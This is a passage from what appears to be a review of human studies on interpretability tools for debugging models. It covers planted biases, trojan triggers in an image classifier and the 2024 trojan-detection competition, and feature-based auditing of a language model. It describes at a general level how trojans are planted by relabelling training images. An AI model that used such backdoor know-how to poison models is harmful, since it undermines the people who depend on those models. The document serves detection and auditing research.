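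In these experiments, the researchers tested whether participants would correct a single output, but did not ask them whether the model had a bug. The coefficients did help the researchers themselves detect the bug. They designed the strange apartments after seeing in the formula that the model would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. The coefficients may have helped them more than the participants because they were looking for inputs that would make the model fail, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

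Making a model easier to follow also doesn't necessarily help people compare models. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people identified the more accurate model.

### An interactive tool for finding bugs

The most favourable results come from practitioners who were looking for faults and had several kinds of explanation. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour to examine a classifier for ten bird species. The researchers told them that an intern who had left had built it, and asked whether the company could deploy it.

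The researchers had planted several spurious correlations and incomplete features through their choice of training photographs. For example, every gila woodpecker in the training data appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. The model had also learned to associate pine grosbeaks with red, although the females are yellow. It recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them. There was also a distribution shift, because the training photographs came from the web and the users would take their own.

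The interface combined heat maps with a global list of concepts such as "cactus" or "green body". To create the list, crowd workers named what the heat maps highlighted, and a program calculated how often each concept occurred with each predicted species. Participants could see which species the model confused, search for images by concept, and read a page on how experts recognise each bird.

Participants identified 3.5 bugs on average, and the most successful found seven. A well-described bug counted as one if the participant also proposed a suitable correction, and as half if they proposed no correction. The researchers judged about two-thirds of the participants successful. Five used the global list for a quick diagnosis and spotted suspicious concepts, such as cactus and water, and the model's heavy reliance on colour.

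Global and local explanations also worked well together. The list showed participants that the model generally identified pine grosbeaks by the colour red. The heat map and photograph showed that the model had labelled one American goldfinch, a yellow bird, as a pine grosbeak because the brightness of the picture made part of it look red. Participants could not have found this cause from the list alone, because none of its concepts described brightness.

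The average of 3.5 overstates what people would find without prompting, because the researchers discussed four specific failures with each participant after free exploration. They also excluded three experienced participants, who had each found fewer than two bugs, from the charts of results. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many bugs the same people would have found from the photographs and labels alone. Balayn and colleagues give the results for individual bugs only in a chart. As in the census study, participants learned about the shift from the briefing, so their noticing it is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

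### How practitioners found the wrong bugs

Participants in the bird study mostly started from species that the model often mislabelled. They thought of faults behind correct labels only when the researchers prompted them or they came across one by accident. Participants in the dog-breed experiments relied on labels in the same way, but those in the bird study had a tool designed to show the features as well.

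It also led them to false conclusions. Some assumed that any feature the heat map highlighted was good if the model had labelled the photograph correctly and bad if it had not. By this reasoning, a cactus would count as a good feature whenever the heat map highlighted it in a correctly labelled photograph of a gila woodpecker. Other participants formed a theory from a handful of images and proposed a correction without checking more images.

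Balayn and colleagues describe one clear case of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. After a few images, a participant decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species. They then looked at photographs of other species, found what they expected, and never worked out which colours and species were a problem. The theory was partly right, which probably made it harder to give up. Because the study describes only one such participant, it can't show how common this is.

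Participants also made errors with the global list when they drew conclusions from concepts that occurred in very few images. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, whatever the image contains. If a concept occurs in only two images, the model still has a 4% chance of mislabeling both. Among 100 such concepts, about four would have an accuracy of zero by chance. Averages can hide rare bugs, but a reviewer who sorted the list by lowest accuracy would see these chance results first.

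Few participants questioned the explanations. Two of the 18 asked how the tool calculated its heat maps, and four doubted that the global list accurately described the model. Every participant examined the same faulty classifier, so the study can't show how many bugs they would have reported in a sound one.

### Forming theories from groups of errors

A tool can also collect a model's mistakes and leave the reviewer to explain them. Slice discovery algorithms search a labelled dataset for groups of similar inputs, called slices, on which the model does badly. For a self-driving car, a slice might consist of stop signs in snow that the model failed to detect. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni similarly suggested that researchers should study explanations for groups of predictions.

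Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups. Their 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field, or had practical experience. The model detected objects in everyday photographs. The researchers planted no bugs because they wanted to study naturally occurring errors.

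One study compared two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, with a simple alternative that showed random mistakes. Each method produced 20 groups of images, four for each of five kinds of object, such as giraffes and broccoli. Every participant saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where the model did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza".

The researchers then checked the descriptions against other photographs. Let D be all images of an object and Φ the images that fit the description. The performance gap is

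Gap(f, Φ) = accuracy of f on D − accuracy of f on Φ,

and a description counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. If the model detects 85% of all stop signs but only 60% of those in snow, the gap is 25 points and "stop signs in snow" is correct. Finding every matching image would have taken too long, so the researchers used samples. They excluded descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136 of the 180.

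| Method | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes, and even with Domino more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. With PlaneSpot, about half were wrong.

Domino's lead may also come partly from how the researchers checked the answers. Domino groups images using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and the researchers also used CLIP to find candidate photographs for each description. If CLIP tends to pick out the same sort of image in both steps, the check could favour Domino. The ranking held when the researchers varied the check, but every version used CLIP.

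The groups could mislead people even when they looked convincing. Participants marked which of the 20 images fitted their description, but the number of matching images had almost no relationship with whether the description was correct. For groups from the two algorithms, 60% of the descriptions that matched at least 15 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions.

For example, suppose a model misses 15% of all stop signs and also 15% of those in snow, so snow makes no difference. From 100 snowy photographs, the algorithm groups the 15 failures with five successes. All 20 images show snow, and the model is wrong on 75% of them. Almost anyone would conclude that the model has trouble with snow, because the group leaves out the 80 other snowy photographs in which it found the sign.

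The participants also often disagreed. Three people described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. A single reviewer's result therefore depends a lot on who the reviewer is.

Slice discovery can also miss bugs because it looks for errors. It would not draw attention to the cactus as long as gila woodpeckers kept appearing with one. Under distribution shift, it needs labelled examples of the new data, as the shop's comparison of clothing and electronics reviews did.

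### Prompts, knowledge and checks

Prompts helped in both studies that used them, although writing them required different amounts of prior knowledge. The warning in the apartment experiments named the two features whose combination was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a tool could detect unusual inputs automatically, but they did not test one. The prompts in the bird study were sometimes more general. Participants reconsidered their theories when the researchers warned them that correct labels do not guarantee good features, and those who were stuck made progress after hearing how others had used the explanations. A tool could give both kinds of advice without anyone knowing the bug in advance.

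Training people to look for faults can also make them too suspicious. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system and highlighted words as local explanations. Some participants first practised debugging on eight reviews, where they judged the advice, adjusted the highlights and received feedback. The researchers hoped this would teach participants when to rely on the system, but the participants underestimated its accuracy and relied on it less.

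This was a reasonable reaction to the practice reviews, where the advice was wrong half the time, compared with 20% of the time in the main task. He and colleagues measured reliance on advice rather than detection of bugs. Still, the result suggests that practice on mostly faulty examples could increase false alarms, so reviewer training should probably include sound models in realistic proportions.

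Domain knowledge helped when it gave people something definite to compare the model with. In the bird study, the page on expert knowledge told participants which features a good classifier should use. Two participants correctly worked out how gila and hairy woodpeckers differ, but they did not consult the page for pine grosbeaks and so missed the difference between males and females. In the census survey, by contrast, respondents saw the model's charts and then used what they knew about marriage and inheritance to justify the model. Reviewers might avoid some of this by writing down the features they expect before opening the explanation. The third apartment experiment indirectly supports this, because people who had estimated the prices beforehand were not misled by the coefficients.

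Experience with machine learning was a less reliable advantage. In the census survey, more experienced respondents tended to be more sceptical, but experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27). In the bird study, people who had worked on image models usually found more bugs, but three experienced participants found fewer than two because they did not want to search for bugs by examining the model's features.

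Interaction is harder to assess because none of the four studies compared an interactive tool with a static version. Participants in the bird study liked switching quickly between images, heat maps and concepts, but only half used the search function. Those who did could check whether a suspicious concept appeared only in images the model got wrong. The data scientist who tested the altered ages could also investigate freely, but became more confident in a faulty model.

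Reviewers need checks that can prove them wrong. Several students in the slice study wanted to see more than the 20 images in each group, and one wanted to retrieve others to test a description. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve examples that contradict the reviewer's theory, whereas most existing tools retrieve examples similar to those that support it. In the snow example, such a tool would retrieve some of the 80 snowy photographs in which the model had found the stop sign.

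## Tests with planted bugs in image classifiers and language models

Counterexamples can show a reviewer that a theory is wrong, but researchers need to know the right answer to score the theory. Johnson and colleagues studied naturally occurring errors, so they had to use samples of photographs to estimate which descriptions were correct. Planting a bug avoids most of this work. If researchers train a classifier on photographs of forks labeled as cicadas, they know that a reviewer who says the classifier labels forks as cicadas is right.

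A network can ignore a signal in its training data, so researchers have to confirm that the model learned the planted association. They also can be sure only of the bug they planted. A reviewer who reports a different fault may be right, because a model trained on ordinary photographs also picks up faults that nobody planted.

### Explanations against a plain display

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether explanations help people find a bias better than a plain display of images sorted by the model's output. They wrote a program that draws imaginary animals out of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs towards the middle of its body, and a "Stretchy" has that pair further out. Leg position runs from 0 to 1, with Peekies at 0.52 or below and Stretchies at 0.48 or above. Between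 0.48 and 0.52, leg position doesn't distinguish the classes, so using other features can improve a model's accuracy.

The researchers planted two biases, one in colour and one in block shape. Among animals whose legs fell near the overlap between the classes, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped to classify animals with ambiguous legs. Animals with clear Peeky legs mostly had cubic blocks and those with clear Stretchy legs mostly had rounded ones, but near the overlap block shape was unrelated to the class. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class throughout.

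To find out which attributes the trained model used, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the prediction flipped. They also calculated R², the share of variation in the model's score that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains.

| Attribute | Predictions flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
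| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Changing the background flipped almost as many predictions as changing the shape, but in no consistent direction. The correct answers were therefore that the model used legs, colour and shape, but not background or posture.

Each of 240 crowd workers, all with an academic degree, saw one of three displays with the same number of images. The plain display was a grid of 50 animals in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The second display showed counterfactuals, which are versions of an input altered to change the model's output. The classifier was an invertible network, which turns an image x into features z = φ(x) and can turn any features back into an image. It scores the image as f(x) = wᵀz + b, so adding αw to z changes the score by exactly αwᵀw, and φ⁻¹(z + αw) is a picture of the altered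 animal. Each row of the second display showed one animal changing in this way.

The third display was a concept list. An algorithm split the network's internal activations into ten components, and the researchers showed the five that correlated best with the score. For each one, workers saw example images with the relevant regions highlighted. The correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.34.

After three tutorial videos, workers judged whether each attribute was relevant to the model. These are the shares of correct answers among the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept:

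| Attribute | Correct answer | Plain display | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Neither explanation beat the plain display overall. Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the plain display (p = 0.441), and people who saw concepts scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which means the concepts misled them. Many wrote that they expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. But the highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, and because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, highlighting a region cannot show a reviewer which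 of its properties matters.

Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but also led to more false reports. Of the people given counterfactuals, 21% said the model used the background, compared with 4% of those given the plain display. The tool had slightly changed the background in the altered pictures, and this misled people who had read the display correctly. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes with a second network and found a change of 0.045 for the background, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded that it was relevant.

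The model relied more on colour than on shape, yet people with the plain display found the shape bias far more often than the colour bias. Shape differed between the columns at the two ends of the grid, where people tended to look, while the colour bias appeared mainly among the animals with ambiguous legs. People's expectations also affected what they found. Some workers reasoned that colour could not be relevant because they saw blue animals of both kinds, and most people who required every image to fit the theory missed the colour bias.

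The researchers excluded people whose written answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task. This removed 9 of the 80 people with the plain display, 18 with counterfactuals and 21 with concepts. A confusing explanation can itself cause a poor answer, so the exclusions may have favoured the explanations by removing some of their worst results.

In pilot studies, people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. If the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments did the same, their ratings of whether a model was ready for sale understate how many noticed the bug.

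### Twelve trojans in one network

Sixt and colleagues built their images to make biases hard to see. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in a classifier that sorts ordinary photographs into 1,000 classes. A trojan is an association between a particular trigger and a wrong output. To plant the trojans, the researchers altered or relabelled a small share of the training images and trained the network for two more passes through the data. Its accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so testing it without the triggers would have shown little sign of the trojans.

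They used four trojans of each of three types:

| Type | Example | Training images affected, per trojan | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar pattern makes it answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object naturally in the image | Fork makes it answer "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

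Two of the patches and two of the styles worked only on images of one class. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but the network learned to ignore the star on other objects.

The nine tools in the test search for images that push the network towards a chosen class. These images show what the network responds to in general, so they are global explanations. Most of them do not come from any dataset, unlike FIND's word clouds, which come from the training texts. In principle they can reveal a trigger that the reviewer has no example of, which is what someone looking for bugs under distribution shift would need.

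The most successful single tool, a robust feature-level adversary, uses an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a small picture. The software pastes the picture into many photographs at random positions and measures how strongly the network favours the target class. It then adjusts the numbers to strengthen that response and repeats the process. A related tool, SNAFUE, replaces the artificial pictures with real ones. It searches 265,457 small natural images for those that the network represents most like the artificial ones. From the 300 best matches, it keeps the ten that fool the network most.

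Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine tools and another 100 who saw the output of all nine together. For every trojan, people looked at ten images per tool and chose which of eight features the images resembled. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The next table averages the results for the four trojans of each type.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
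|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, a search for trojan triggers | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
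| Robust adversary, single pictures | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Robust adversary, trained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

(Feature visualisation creates images that strongly activate a neuron. Fourier and CPPN are two ways of encoding the image during the search.)

The best overall rate, 49%, somewhat overstates how many people recognised the trigger. If a share k recognises it and everyone else guesses at random, the share of correct answers is p = k + (1 − k)/8. With p = 0.49, k is about 0.42. The difference between the 49% rate and the best single tool's rate was not statistically significant.

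### Why people missed the styles

Averaged over the nine separate tools, people identified 40% of the natural objects, 33% of the patches and 14% of the styles. Stronger bugs were not easier to find. People identified styles about as often as they would have by guessing, even though styles almost always changed the network's output. Natural objects changed it less than half the time.

The likely reason is that several of the tools produce a small picture to paste into a photograph, which can look like a fork or an apple but hardly like a whole photograph in the style of wood grain. The two kinds of robust adversary and SNAFUE also use generators or collections of real images, which presumably gives them an advantage with real objects. Only 8% of people who saw all nine outputs chose the right style, well below chance, so the pictures must have looked more like some of the wrong options than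 the right one.

Other differences between the types complicate the comparison. People chose between words when the trigger was a natural object, but between pictures when it was a patch or style. Each natural trojan also affected about twice as many training images as each of the others, and a fork is easier to recognise and name than a texture. The experiment shows that people had great difficulty with styles when using these tools, but it cannot separate the effect of the trigger from the effects of the tools and the questions.

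How easily people recognised a trojan depended heavily on the tool. With single pictures from the robust adversary, 98% of people recognised the fork, but only 1% did with the trained generator, a variant of the same method. For the strawberry patch, the figures were 10% with single pictures and 69% with the generator. Every patch and natural object had at least one tool with which more than two-thirds of people succeeded, but a reviewer who does not know the answer cannot tell which tool to rely on. Showing people all nine outputs did not solve this, since only 35% then recognised the strawberry.

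Triggers that depended on a particular kind of object were also harder to find. Averaged over the nine tools, people's recognition rate was 43% for the two patches that worked on any image and 24% for the two that worked on only one class. With only two patches in each group, the gap could be due to the particular pictures used. Still, real bugs often depend on a combination of conditions, such as the phrase about a child's age that causes errors only in reviews of electronics.

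Multiple-choice tests can make a useless tool look successful. TABOR's output looked essentially like random noise, but 45% of people chose the correct answer, jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the other options.

The survey also tested only part of detection. People did not have to decide whether the network had a bug, and they never saw output from a clean network, so the results contain no false-alarm rate. The researchers also gave the tools the target class and, where it mattered, the source class. Someone auditing an unfamiliar network would have to inspect the pictures for up to 1,000 classes and notice that one set looked wrong. The 49% is best read as how often people can name a trigger after someone has found the affected class and narrowed the possibilities to eight.

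Casper and colleagues also tested 16 feature-attribution methods, without human participants. They gave each method images that already contained a trigger patch and compared its heat map with the patch's true location. Most methods did little better than a simple program that marks edges. Only occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes, beat the program consistently. The test was also easier than finding an unknown bug, because a reviewer would first have to find an image containing the trigger.

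### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues had developed the three tools with the highest overall rates in the survey, so it was useful to let other researchers try. Casper and colleagues ran a competition that ended in March 2024. Its main task was to beat 49% on the same 12 trojans, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that a team led by Yun set a new record with an improved version of the trained generator from the 2023 study, though they give the team's rate only in a chart. No method solved the style triggers, and they suggest these may be too hard for crowd workers to interpret.

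A second task was closer to real detection. The network contained four more trojans, triggered by natural objects that the organisers kept secret. It labelled images containing a spoon "lawn mower", those with a carrot "drum", those with a chair "coho salmon" and those with a potted plant "punching bag". The entrants were researchers who could use any method but had no list of eight options to choose from. The report describes only the triggers as revealed afterwards, so the entrants probably knew the four target classes.

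The five entries made 15 correct guesses out of 20. All five found the spoon, four found the chair, three found the carrot, and three found the potted plant. Nguyen, who used SNAFUE, found only the spoon. Moore's team and the team of Tagade and Rumbelow each found three. Nicolson and Yun's team each found all four, although these triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of images.

Both perfect entries came from methods that compare the network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, works like TCAV but needs only a word for each concept instead of example images. It ranks words from a language model by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to each one than a standard network trained on the same kind of photographs. A word such as "reel" might matter for the salmon class in both networks and drop out of the ranking, while "chair" would matter only in the faulty one. Yun's team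 also looked for classes that the trojaned network confused but a clean one did not.

This comparison provides the reference value that the cause-for-concern scores lacked. But a company that trains a model on its own data usually has no clean version, and if it had one, it could use that instead. The comparison is realistic when someone has modified a public model, or when a new version replaces one that reviewers have already examined. It helps little if both networks learned the same natural bug from the same data.

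### Marking spurious concepts in a list

A concept bottleneck model calculates m concept scores φ(x) from an image, then predicts the class from those scores alone, usually with a linear formula. The list of concepts and their weights is a global explanation, and deleting a concept changes the model directly.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, asked six computer science graduate students to mark spurious concepts in such lists for two kinds of model. PIP-Net learned about 100 to 200 visual concepts, and the students saw the ten image patches that most activated each one. The Post-hoc CBM had roughly 10 to 30 concepts described in words, such as "forest" or "olive crown".

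Each student judged both kinds of model on two datasets with known spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, models classify birds as waterbirds or land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. In MetaShift, models classify animals as cats or dogs, and the misleading signal is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model is least accurate. "Removed" means the researchers deleted the marked concepts, and "retrained" means they also trained the model further on the original data. CBDebug is Enouen and Galhotra's own retraining method.

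| Dataset and concepts | Agreement between students | Before | Removed | Retrained | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, patches | 97.9% | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| MetaShift, patches | 82.4% | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Waterbirds, words | 51.4% | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| MetaShift, words | 44.8% | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

The students agreed less about words than about patches, although words seem easier to understand. A student could take the Waterbirds model's concept "tree-clinging-like body" for a legitimate description of a bird's shape or for a sign of trees in the background. Ten example patches might have shown which was right. However, Enouen and Galhotra do not explain how they calculated agreement. If they counted concepts that both students left unmarked, PIP-Net's long lists could have raised its agreement figures.

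Deleting the marked concepts made the word-based models less accurate, because they had so few concepts and relied so heavily on the background that little remained to distinguish the classes. Ordinary retraining also reintroduced the bias. The most important concepts for land birds had included "forest" and "tree", and after removal and retraining the model used "bamboo". Judging the students by accuracy after removal would therefore have made their choices look bad, even if every concept they marked was spurious.

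CBDebug makes better use of the students' answers by giving more weight to training images that break the pattern. Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on water then make up 47.5% of the data and waterbirds on land 2.5%. If the researchers shuffled the labels, each combination would make up 25%. CBDebug trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that an example comes from the shuffled data, and uses the weight

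u = η / (1 − η).

With perfect estimates, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 25/47.5 ≈ 0.53 and a waterbird on land gets 25/2.5 = 10. Each combination then has the same total weight, so the background no longer predicts the class. CBDebug also adds marked concepts to some images that fit the bias, for example by pasting a patch of bamboo into a photo of a waterbird on water.

This may be why the students' low agreement did little harm. If one student marks "beach" and another marks "lake", both concepts identify mostly the same photographs, and either can expose the imbalance. However, the results varied a lot. The final accuracy of the word-based Waterbirds model had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

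The study is a weak test of human detection. The instructions described shortcut learning, gave the example of wolves and snow, and told the students that the researchers had added possibly spurious concepts to the word lists. The students never had to decide whether a model was faulty, and Enouen and Galhotra do not report how often the students found the planted signals. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, also marked the word lists. It removed more concepts than the students on average, and CBDebug with its choices reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift.

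### Features of language models

Researchers can write a list of concepts for birds more easily than for everything a language model might discuss. They therefore often extract features from the model's own activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. If h is the list of activations at one point in a text, the autoencoder rebuilds it as

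ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ,

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and aᵢ ≥ 0 is its strength at that point. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + … + aₘ).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most strengths at zero. A person or another model works out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. The whole dictionary is a global explanation, while a list of the features active on one text is a local one.

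Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ran a small audit with such features. They modelled it on work by Marks and colleagues, who had used an interpretability technique to detect a problematic bias that a language model acquired in training. They trained two transformers on online comments and included toxic comments in the training data of only one. The reviewer was a language model, Qwen3-14B, and no people took part. It saw a comment and between one and five of the most important features, and had to decide whether the transformer had learned from toxic comments.

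The design separates the information in an explanation from the use a reviewer makes of it. Let V be everything the reviewer sees, s the truth about the model, a the reviewer's answer and u(a, s) the score, which here is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An ideal reviewer who knows all the relevant probabilities achieves on average

R_V = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | V]].

No reviewer with the same information can do better on average. With three features, the explanation alone came within about 4% of the total value available in the task, and further features added almost nothing. But the simulated reviewer's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and it rose by only 2 percentage points with three and 4 with five. Most of the useful information went unused, as it may have in the heat maps that Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could process.

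The study had no condition with randomly chosen features, so even the 4 points may not come entirely from what the features meant. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the 2018 experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, in which participants saw highlighted words. Real highlights raised their accuracy by 10 points, and random highlights raised it by 7.

There is a good theoretical reason to give auditors access to a model's internals. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reviewer gains nothing from an explanation that depends only on the input and output, because the reviewer already has that information. Internal features can add information. Suppose two language models respond identically to a comment, but a feature for insults is active in only one of them. A reviewer can use that feature to distinguish the models even though their responses are the same. The simulated audit did not test how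 much internal features add to searching the training data or questioning the model, since the reviewer could do neither.

### Are planted bugs realistic?

One objection to all these tests is that planted bugs are more clearly defined than natural ones. A trojan has one trigger and one wrong output, and can be described in a short questionnaire answer. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia models was not so clearly defined. Networks also tend to learn trojans especially strongly, so Casper and colleagues accept that finding them may be much easier than real debugging.

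The usual reply is that failure on an easy case is still informative. Casper and colleagues call trojan discovery a basic sanity check for the 2024 competition. Sixt and colleagues similarly argue that a method that cannot help people separate colour from shape in their block animals is unlikely to help with photographs in which the relevant features also overlap. On this view, a good tool should easily beat the plain display in their study and the 49% in the trojan survey.

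The reply holds only if planted bugs are easier to find than natural ones, and a bug can be easier in one respect and harder in another. The trojans were strong but affected very few training images, whereas a natural bias may influence thousands of decisions and show up in an average. No real-world cause links a smiley to the label "bullfrog", so a reviewer cannot reason towards that bug as a physician might with asthma. A style applied to a whole photograph may also be harder to recognise than most natural bugs. Casper and colleagues (2023) say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool.

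A tool's failure is most informative when the planted bug is the kind the tool is meant to find. The concept display had to show which visible properties a model used, and people using it did worse than guessing, which is strong evidence against it. The failure on styles is weaker evidence against a tool designed to find local patches. Success carries over to ordinary models less well than failure does, whether or not the bug matches the tool. When 98% of people recognise a fork among eight options, the tool has drawn a recognisable fork, but a reviewer of an ordinary model would still have to choose the right class out of 1,000 and realise that forks do not belong in that class.

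## Designing a human study of a debugging tool

Unlike in the trojan survey, participants in a study of detection must judge whether anything is wrong with a model, without a list of answers to choose from. The design below tests whether a tool like FIND helps more with conspicuous bugs than with subtle ones. The examples use the hypothetical shop's sentiment classifier, which was trained on clothing reviews and later used on electronics reviews.

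### Bias and shift in easy and hard forms

The survey compared an obvious bias with a less obvious shift, so any difference in detection could come from the type of bug or from how visible it was. Suppose reviewers catch 92.5% of obvious bugs and 42.5% of subtle ones, regardless of type. If three-quarters of the bias bugs in a study are obvious but only a quarter of the shift bugs are, reviewers will catch 80% of the bias bugs and 55% of the shift bugs. Bias would look much easier to find, although the type of bug made no difference. If half the bugs of each type were obvious, both rates would be 67.5%.

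Each type therefore needs both forms. For the shop, the planted bugs could look like this:

| | Conspicuous | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Group bias | "My husband" counts as a sign of a negative review | "Petite" counts as a sign of a negative review |
| Distribution shift | A discount code counts as praise | "My 3 year old" counts as praise |

Most clothing reviewers who write "my husband" or "petite" are women, so both cues make the classifier misjudge more of women's positive reviews. But "petite" next to "too small" in a word cloud looks like an ordinary complaint about fit. Satisfied clothing customers might have added the discount code to their reviews, while electronics customers add it whether or not they are satisfied.

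Researchers have to grade how visible each bug is before the main study. If they call a bug subtle because reviewers missed it, the claim that reviewers miss subtle bugs becomes true by definition. They could grade bugs with a rule about the display, such as how large the cue appears and whether legitimate words surround it, and check the grades with a separate group of people. Reviewers can still be expected to find more of the conspicuous bugs, so it would be more informative to measure how much the tool adds to what people find without it, and whether detection rates for bias and shift still differ when the two are equally visible.

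The conspicuous and subtle cues should also affect the same number of reviews and change the classifier's output equally often. Otherwise, a difference in frequency or strength could be mistaken for a difference in visibility.

### Planting a bug that looks natural

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, set out what a good planted cue, or decoy, needs in text classification. Let X be the dataset and X^d the texts that contain decoy d. They define three quantities:

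- **Applicability**, a_d = |X^d|, is the number of texts with the decoy.
- **Coverage**, c_d = a_d / |X|, is their share of the dataset.
- **Productivity**, p_d, is the share of the texts in X^d that have the most common label in X^d.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 clothing reviews. Of the 400 that contain "my … year old", 285 are positive, so the productivity is 285/400, or about 0.71. If the researchers delete 100 of the 115 negative ones, the productivity rises to 285/300 = 0.95, with a coverage of about 3%.

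A decoy must also be adoptable, meaning the model will learn it. It has to be common enough and either simpler or much more productive than the legitimate clues. The type of model matters too, because a model that ignores word order can't learn a decoy based on word positions.

Finally, a decoy should be natural. Earlier researchers inserted "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones at random places. The resulting sentences were ungrammatical, so people could spot the decoy without any explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead removed every negative review that contained "movie" and left the other reviews unchanged, so someone reading a single review can't tell that anything is missing.

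They then tested the model on reviews that contained "movie", and it was 47.5% accurate, about the same as guessing. This confirmed that the model had learned the decoy, although fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained it. As a general check, Idahl and colleagues suggest comparing the model with one trained on the original data by testing both on the original dataset. For rare decoys, that comparison should use only the affected texts. If accuracy on those texts would otherwise have been 90%, the drop to 47.5% would lower overall accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, which researchers could mistake for chance.

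### Sound models and a baseline

About half of the models in the study should have no planted bug, so that researchers can count false alarms. Ideally, each bug-free model has the same architecture as a faulty one and almost the same data, but with the cue balanced between positive and negative reviews. "My husband" then appears in the training texts of both models but skews the predictions of only the faulty one. If gender words appeared only in the faulty models' training texts, reviewers could succeed by objecting to any gender word.

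These models may still have natural bugs, so researchers should test any report of an unplanned fault on new data before counting it as a false alarm.

In the baseline condition, other reviewers get the same sample of reviews with the classifier's labels, but no word clouds. Without this group, the study would credit the tool with everything people could have found by reading the labels. Past experiments give little reason to assume that explanations help. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe an experiment in which fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases. None of three popular explanation methods improved the analysts' decisions compared with showing only the model's score.

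### Instructions, questions and time

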